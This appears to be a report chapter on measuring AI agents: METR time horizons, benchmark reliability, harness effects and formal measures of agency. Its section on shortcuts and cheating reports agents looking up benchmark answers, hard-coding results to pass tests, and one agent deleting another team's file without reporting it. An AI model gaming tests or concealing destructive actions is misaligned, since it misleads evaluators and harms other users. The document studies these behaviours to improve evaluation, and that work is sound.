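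An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, because METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

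### Half-lives

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's data also fitted a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The two formulas agree at the horizon and differ elsewhere, as these figures for an agent with a one-hour horizon show.

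| Task length | METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Ord's half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Ord judged that the two curves fitted the data about equally well and preferred the half-life because it needs only one number per agent. It would also suggest that success declines because long tasks have many parts that must all go right, and agents seldom recover when one goes wrong. People's success declined more slowly. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the real figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the slower decline might arise because the data mixed people of different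 ability.

The same problem affects agents when tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. If it gets through the first 10 minutes of a task, it has a 78% chance of getting through the next 10. If it gets through the first 100 minutes, that chance is 93%. The chance rises because the agent has already failed nearly all the harder tasks by then. Its failure rate within each task stays the same, even though it seems to become more reliable the further it gets.

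Ord changed his mind in 2026 after other researchers fitted more flexible curves, and concluded that agents' rate of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's kind of curve cannot show whether the rate falls. If the curve is no steeper than a certain limit, a falling, constant or rising rate could have produced it, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks.

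If the rate of failure is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. Likewise, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. Read this way, the data suggest that the rate of failure rises within a task, the opposite of what the curves had seemed to show.

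Even this reading holds only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption with two open reasoning models and a task in which software could check every step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, before the agent has made any mistakes. Horizons can still be useful for describing how often agents finish tasks of a given length, but the shape of the curve is poor evidence about why agents fail.

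### From one hour to 27 hours

When METR published its method in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November 2026 puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

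The rise in horizons is strong evidence that language models can do more than talk. To finish a software task that takes a person three working days, an agent has to run commands, read the output and change course many times. But developers have trained recent models on this sort of work, so the rise does not show how much of the ability came from learning to predict text.

METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement and whose answers software cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving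 on tasks that are hard to score.

Both tasks end in a piece of writing and neither requires operating anything complicated, yet models did not find them easier than three days of software engineering. The results fit better with a divide between work that a program can check and work that it cannot than with one between text and action. Training with rewards requires a quick, reliable way to score each attempt, which developers have for code and mathematics but not for the choice of a research direction. METR chose only a few such tasks, related to AI research, so they are weak evidence about judgement in nursing or management.

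### Software, screens and cars

A time horizon measured on software tasks can be badly wrong for other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving cars. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On two benchmarks where agents use websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

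Computer use was nevertheless improving at a similar rate, about two years behind. If the progress claim is right, such a gap is expected, because one ability rises after the other, but the gap would have made any estimate of one ability's level from the other's unreliable. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on one of the benchmarks, according to its builders. This would explain why models that reasoned well about a task could not carry it out. Self-driving improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

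If the ratio from 2025 still held, a software horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a computer-use horizon of 16 to 40 minutes. This is only an illustration, because the ratio is more than a year old and came from a few noisy benchmarks. In 2026 METR still expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people pay for.

A horizon is informative only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and this isn't true of all tasks. Models answered questions about long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, probably because a question about an hour-long video may concern only a few moments in it. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR was surprised by this and has no explanation.

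### Objections and METR's replies

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, pointed out that progress that year was in the range of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed around 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of the roughly six lasting two to four. Those longer tasks were mostly cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have held back on training its models in cybersecurity. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can change a model's horizon substantially. The critique added that other developers were openly training models on cybersecurity and machine learning, so those models' horizons might grow faster than their general ability.

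One of the original paper's main authors agreed about the number and choice of tasks. In a list of the method's limitations for METR, he wrote that any task software can grade can also be used to train models, which makes it hard to build tests that don't overstate the models' ability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, later expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of an early GPT-4 by 57%. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

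The figures for individual models are also imprecise. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger set of tasks narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours. METR (2026) has acknowledged that its results became more sensitive to analysis choices as models completed most of its tasks, and that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

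METR replies that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon, and that horizons have grown so much that even large errors hardly affect that rate. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It adjusted the human times to account for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the timings could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the growth rate itself wrong.

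However, a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Readers of the critique pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 75% of METR's tasks and GPT-5 completed 70%, but that converting these scores into human time gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon about twice as long. This makes it twice as capable only if human time is the right scale.

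The most important practical objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained, so people and models start with the same information, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR accepts this, comparing its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says that someone who knew the project would be quicker. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do a professional's full day of work. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents struggled more in messy settings, where feedback was unclear or they had to find information themselves. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons in real research work are tens of times shorter than projections from METR's results suggest.

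### Succeeding every time

An employer can learn little from a 50% horizon about work in which failure has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all of them free of faults. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98% and would seem to have no 99% horizon.

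For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, Ord's half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, and METR's curve with β = 0.6 implies about 8 minutes. Nobody has tested either estimate. On Ord's model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Six doublings would take roughly four years at the old rate of growth and less than two at the current rate.

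Agents with the same 50% success rate can also behave very differently. One might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the rest, while another might have an even chance on each. METR reports that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, repeated attempts at a task in METR's data all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. This consistency is useful to an employer who can find out which tasks an agent handles well, but it also means that an agent that fails a task will often fail again when rerun.

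## What agent benchmarks measure and where they mislead

Every agent score, including a time horizon, depends on someone's decision about what counts as success. Graders usually inspect the results an agent leaves behind, but a grading program checks only what its designers thought of, and agents often do things nobody expected.

### Four widely used benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and a user's description of a bug or missing feature, and has to edit the code to fix the bug or add the feature. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen and that failed until the project's developers solved the problem. It also runs tests that passed all along, to check that the agent has not broken anything.

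τ²-Bench puts the agent in customer service, with a written policy and a simulated customer played by another language model. The grader compares the company's database at the end with the one a correct agent would have left. In some tasks the customer also has to do something, such as change a setting on their phone, and the agent can only explain how.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which compares 27 agent benchmarks, reports that OSWorld has 369 tasks on real desktop systems, each with its own grading script. The agent typically looks at screenshots and sends mouse clicks and keystrokes. GAIA has 466 questions that require browsing, opening files or several steps of reasoning. Its grader checks only a short final answer, as in a text test, although the agent usually has to act to find it.

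A benchmark can separate models only if some of them pass tasks that others fail. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) measures how informative a task is by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an agent passes it. The value is 0.25 for a task that half of agents pass and about 0.05 for one that 95% pass. On most of the benchmarks in the study, tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% were enough to rank agents accurately, so researchers could skip 44% to 70% of the tasks.

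Chance also limits what a benchmark can show about the best models. If two models each score about 90% on n tasks, with one attempt per task, luck alone will usually produce a gap of up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n)

This comes to 3.7 percentage points for SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 for GAIA, 4.3 for OSWorld and 5.0 for τ²-Bench, which has 279 tasks. The real limits are somewhat lower, because the formula treats models' results as independent, although models tend to fail the same tasks. Even so, once the leading models pass 90%, a lead of two or three points on any of these benchmarks is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

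### Passing without the skill and failing with it

Some graders accept wrong results, and some tasks don't require the skill they are supposed to test. Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks in 2025 and found problems of this kind in seven. The original τ-bench, for example, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the database should not change, so an agent that does nothing leaves it in the correct state. SWE-bench Verified had too few tests for some problems, which let incomplete repairs pass.

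A repair can also pass a project's tests without being ready for its maintainers to accept. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on nearly 40% of them, but METR judged that none of it was ready to accept. Common problems were too few new tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. The sample was small and the model is old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current agents produce acceptable code. But test suites still check only how a program behaves, so they can miss problems that matter to maintainers, who have to read the code and build on it.

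Scores can also be too low. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models from 2025 or earlier on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They examined the logs from three benchmarks closely and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Instructions can also lower scores. Agents on AssistantBench, which tests whether they can find information on the web, were told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was not sure it had enough evidence.

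### Shortcuts and cheating

An agent with a browser can look up a benchmark's answers during the test, so keeping the questions out of its training data is not enough. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 logs for shortcuts and other behaviours, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the official answers in a public copy of the benchmark or a research paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests, instead of computing them.

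The log search also exposed a human error that could not have been found from the final scores alone. A harness supplied with the original τ-bench gave agents worked examples taken from the test itself. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they left the results out.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because the projects it uses are public and their developers have already published the fixes. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its search may have missed others. UK AISI counts an agent as cheating if the agent leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It also treats its figures as minimums.

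Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A grader that measured only free space would have counted this run as a success.

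We cannot subtract these cheating rates from scores on other benchmarks, because the opportunities to cheat are different. But if a model cheats in most runs of Gray Swan's test, someone should read its logs before trusting a high score elsewhere. A pass by a model that seldom cheats is fairly good evidence that it did the task.

A single success rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are. An agent that declines to book a flight and one that books it with the wrong credit card both score zero, but only the second has cost the customer money. Kapoor and colleagues found credit card mistakes in their flight-booking logs.

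### How much of the score comes from the harness

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, which is why GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose so much with its developer's own adapter. Kapoor and colleagues found that harnesses built for one benchmark beat a general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Part of a high score can therefore come from task knowledge that engineers built into the harness.

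The harness seems to affect scores more than rankings. Ndzomga predicted agents' scores on a whole benchmark from results on some of its tasks. R², which is 1 when predicted scores are perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average, was 0.90 at best when the data included the same harnesses. It fell to 0.65 for agents using a harness absent from the data, but the predictions still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. This is good evidence that a well-chosen set of tasks still ranks agents correctly when the harness is new, but it does not show that the better of two models in one harness will also be better in another.

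ShellBench tests that directly with 100 everyday tasks. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models on them in five harnesses, covering every combination but one. The four best models had these success rates.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | Codex | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 63.0% | 53.2% |
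| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 60.0% | 54.1% |

Among the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.4%. The rest came from particular pairings of model and harness, and from chance. The harness's share was so small because the models ranged from very weak to very strong. Among the five best, it was 16.5%. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi harness but lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code, which is made by Fable's developer, Anthropic.

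The rank correlation between Pi and Claude Code shows the same pattern, at 0.81 for all 12 models but 0 for the four in the table. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, but people choosing an agent usually compare only a few good ones, and a result from a different harness may not help them much.

Changing how much effort models spend on reasoning before they act can also reverse a comparison. Koc and colleagues later added seven models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. At the lowest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.1%, but at the highest, GPT-6.2 Astra led by 66.4% to 64.3%.

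### A competition with hidden tasks

Developers can keep adjusting an agent until its score on a public leaderboard rises, even if it gets no better at anything else. Ranking the agents again on hidden tasks can reveal this. The organisers of a 2025 competition based on AssetOpsBench did so, and *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses the outcome. Agents had to answer requests about industrial cooling equipment, such as which faults a temperature sensor could detect or which repairs to do together.

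Every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, and changed only the software around it. In the planning track, teams improved how the agent drew up a plan, and the organisers' software carried it out. In the execution track, the planning stayed fixed and teams improved how the agent carried out the plan. The public and hidden rounds each had 11 tasks.

In planning, the public and hidden rankings agreed moderately well. The first paper's main analysis gives a rank correlation of 0.69 for 20 teams, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure. An appendix to the first paper gives 0.62, with a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two rankings were unrelated) of 0.04. A correlation of 0.62 would have a p-value of about 0.004 with 20 teams and 0.04 with 11, so the appendix's correlation probably covers only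 the 11 teams that competed in both tracks.

For execution, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13. The first paper concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance", but only 13 teams took part. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. With an interval that wide, the public ranking could be fairly useful or badly misleading.

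Eleven tasks are also too few to measure any one team well. If a team has an even chance of completing each task, the standard deviation of its result is √(11 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.7 tasks, and the standard deviation of the difference between two rounds is about 2.3. The leader of the public execution ranking fell from eight completed tasks to five, and two other teams rose from five to seven. Changes of this size are unsurprising even if no team's ability changed. All the teams used the same model, so their abilities may have been close, which would make the order depend even more on luck.

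Many of the hidden tasks closely resembled the public ones. One public task was to summarize a machine's events in June 2020, and the hidden version covered only the first week of that month. Noise is the simpler explanation for why the public execution ranking seemed not to carry over to such similar tasks. If the failure were real, it would be a serious problem for agent leaderboards.

The final ranking also depended on a scaling mistake. The organisers intended 10% of each track's score to reflect how closely an agent's text matched a reference answer. But they scored this match from 0 to 1 and everything else from 0 to 100, so it hardly counted. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place.

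Teams that did well at planning were not clearly better at execution. The correlation between a team's best scores in the two tracks was 0.41 (p = 0.21). Because the model was the same throughout, the scores compare how well teams wrote two different pieces of software, and they don't show that a model's planning ability poorly predicts its ability to act.

### Everyday tasks in messy folders

Koc and colleagues based ShellBench on the kinds of requests people make to personal assistants. They grouped more than 10 million real requests by topic and had developers build tasks from the common topics. For each task, the agent gets a short request and a folder of emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages, with a median of 188 files. Some files are out of date, some contradict each other and most are irrelevant to the request. For 90 of the 100 tasks, a language model grades the result against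 a list of conditions, and the agent passes only if the result meets all of them.

The first results, from November 2026, cover 53,100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average across harnesses, at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. These differences are too small to show which of the three is best. The weakest of the 12 models averaged 18.8%, so the benchmark does separate strong models from weak ones.

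In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group of friends and write a note naming the files that settled the budget and timing. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that another party has hired it for the evening. Another restaurant has a table, but at a branch too far away. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. 331 attempts failed only because they did not name the required files, and they got the same grade as an attempt that chose an unavailable restaurant.

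An agent that scores 62.5% may therefore still produce useful results in the attempts it fails. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found the information but left it out of its answer. A harness that made agents check their answer against the request might prevent some of these failures without a better model.

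As in METR's data, repeated attempts at a task often had the same outcome. When GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times, it succeeded every time on 48.8% of tasks and failed every time on 24.9%. If it had the same 62.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, these figures would be about 24% and 5%.

The grading is open to dispute. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the attempts and was also one of the models under test. People checked 278 of its decisions on individual conditions and agreed with 89.9%. They overturned 16 of its 80 fails but only 12 of its 198 passes. Since one wrong fail on a condition fails a whole attempt, the true success rates may be somewhat higher. People did not grade complete attempts, so the size of the difference is unknown. In a separate check, the model graded 40 unchanged results repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

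ShellBench's main addition to cleaner tests is a check for harm during ordinary work. Agents using the original 12 models broke at least one safety condition in 15.7% of attempts. Including seven later models raised the rate to 17.1%. More successful models were not always safer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest success rate of the original 12 but broke a safety condition in 20.6% of attempts, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

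Some of these safety failures were omissions too. Among the public tasks, agents most often broke a condition that required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an agent that never mentioned the child failed it. Other failures would have cost money, as in a task about freight bills where 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Across the original 12 models, 26,151 attempts met every condition for correctness. About one in ten of these still broke a safety condition, which a benchmark that checked only correctness would have missed.

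## How agency itself is measured

An agent benchmark measures how often a system produces the right result, which is different from agency. A script that emails a payment reminder every Friday may succeed for years without pursuing any goal, and if the customer changes address, it keeps sending reminders to the old one. Someone who spends all day looking for a lost dog is pursuing a goal even if they never find it. The difference matters for forecasting because a system that pursues a goal should try another method when the usual one fails, while a script works only in the conditions its author expected.

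The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and says the standard view explains action in terms of intention. We still have to decide which systems have intentions.

### Two philosophical accounts

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is an objective fact about a person's insides, like having a virus, with the view that it is more like having style, which depends partly on who is judging. His own approach starts from prediction. We can predict what a machine will do from its physical make-up, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense given them. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance, and thinks we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it.

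A chess program passes this test because its opponent cannot follow its millions of calculations but can predict that it will try to save its queen. A thermostat is a borderline case. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees correctly predicts what it does, but so does knowing that it closes a switch when the temperature drops. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a stricter condition, that describing something as wanting must connect facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. Saying that an animal wants food meets this condition, because the animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. A thermostat fails it because a single mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

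A chat model easily passes a test of agency based on whether assuming a goal helps predict behavior. Nobody can work out its replies from its billions of parameters, but assuming that it is trying to answer the question predicts them quite well. However, the goals that best explain a model's conversation may not explain what it does during a task, as the knowing-doing gap shows.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent, rather than relying on whether an observer finds it useful to describe a system as one. The system must define its own boundary, actively shape its interaction with its surroundings, and do so according to norms that come from itself. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but it is not the agent because the mother does the warming. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors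 are not actions because they serve no norm of the person's. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it produces and repairs itself and would die if it stopped regulating its exchanges with its environment.

A thermostat does not meet these conditions, because its manufacturer decides where it begins and ends and its owner sets the temperature. A chess program does not meet them either, because losing does not affect whether it continues to exist. *Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the conditions to ChatGPT and concludes that it is not a genuine agent, because it does not sustain itself, its developers define what counts as success, and it mainly reacts. The paper grants that more of what happens originates with a model when its output is fed back to it, especially when developers add tools.

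Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things. Their definition includes bacteria but excludes most software, even a program that can rebuild a company's payment system. Such a program could do the job without being an agent in their sense, so the definition has little bearing on the action claim.

### Predicting a choice between two actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They calculate how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice, the prediction is

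p(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b))

where U(a) is how well action a serves the goal on average, and the sum runs over all the available actions. β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action gets almost all the probability. This form of prediction has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. With k available actions, the maximum entropy goal-directedness is

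MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/k)]

The average is over what the system actually does. If it makes several choices, their terms add up.

In the researchers' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese has a value of 1 and no cheese a value of −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives a predicted probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

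| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time but scores 0, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict its turns. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that gets it 80% of the time, because consistently avoiding something is also evidence of a goal.

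MacDermott and colleagues also measured perfect agents on a small grid as they enlarged the target area. The agents' scores fell because more routes led to success, so reaching the target was weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. For the same reason, passing an easy benchmark task is weak evidence that an agent was pursuing the goal.

The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. If any goal is allowed, a system that always gives the same output to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. To learn what a model is pursuing, we have to look at the effects of its text.

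### Changing what an action does

A mouse can still score well on the formula by coincidence. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that always turned left would score the full 0.69, even if it had never noticed the cheese. Moving the cheese would show whether the mouse was responding to it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds such changes into its definition of an agent, which is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

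Their mouse stands on ice, between a square on its left and one on its right. It moves in its chosen direction with probability p and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 70%, so right is the better choice. If the researchers change q to 0.1, it falls to 30%, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. It should also go left if they leave the cheese alone but change p to 0.25, since it would then usually slip in the direction it wanted. In symbols, the test is whether

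P(π | do(m)) ≠ P(π | do(m′))

where π is the rule the system uses to choose, and m and m′ are two ways in which the world could respond to its actions. As before, do() means that the researchers impose the change. They also check that the system stops adapting once its actions have no effect, because otherwise it may be changing for some unrelated reason.

The same kind of experiment distinguishes goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, because its position was only a means to its goal, the cheese.

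A stone that happens to block a pipe fails the test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat fails because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent when they include the process that created it. They treat most programs trained by trial and reward the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually does not.

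Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on how it chooses its moves. Suppose the rules change so that the first player to lose all their pieces wins. A program that searches ahead for winning positions would play differently once someone entered the new rule, but one that only imitates recorded games would not.

A language model's parameters also stay fixed after training, but it can read about a change and respond to it. If the description of our shop's refund tool now says it issues store credit, an agent should stop using it for customers who are owed cash. Lv and colleagues ran a similar test with altered tools, and their small models adapted only in part. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents and goals only if every agent responds optimally to every change, so their guarantee doesn't cover a model that adapts only some of the time.

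The causal test can also reveal influence that designers did not intend. Other researchers had proposed that a recommendation system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to manipulate people. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such a model from past clicks. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, the predicted clicks would then change, and so would the system's behaviour. By the causal test, the system could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

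### How much an agent's actions determine

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions reveal about what happens later, without reference to any particular goal. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it as the average of

log₂ [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

where s is the current state, a is the agent's action and s* is the state a random number of steps later. Suppose an agent clicks each of four links equally often, and each opens a different page. If we know which link it clicked, we know the next page for certain, but otherwise each page has a probability of 1/4. The action therefore carries log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information about the next page. If all four links open the same login page, it carries none.

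An agent that always clicks the same link also scores zero, even if it is the right link, because we learn nothing new from its action. The measure therefore requires records of an agent pursuing many different goals. If rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, an agent's empowerment sets a lower limit on its average reward, so Song and colleagues expected empowerment to indicate general ability.

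Text makes the calculation difficult because two sentences can describe the same state, and a method that counts states would treat them as different. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first converts each observation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Neural networks then learn to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch of others. They do this once from the current observation o alone, which gives a score f, and once from the observation and the action a, which gives a score g. The estimate of empowerment is the average of

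g(o, a, o*) − f(o, o*)

where o* is the later observation. In two small games where the researchers could calculate empowerment directly, the rank correlation between the estimates and the direct values was 0.80 to 0.94. Without step-by-step reasoning, agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

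They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of mock websites, where agents earned more reward for succeeding in fewer steps. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Pooling all four sites gave a correlation of only 0.39. In customer service the correlation was 0.71, but that figure comes from just three sizes of one model in two settings.

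An agent can have high empowerment and still fail at its task, so empowerment cannot replace a test of success. One model left the mock Reddit site for the real one in 40% of its attempts, which gave it many new pages to visit but did not complete its tasks. In the retail part of the customer-service test, the smaller models had higher empowerment than the larger ones. They invented invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages, so their actions affected what came next without being useful.

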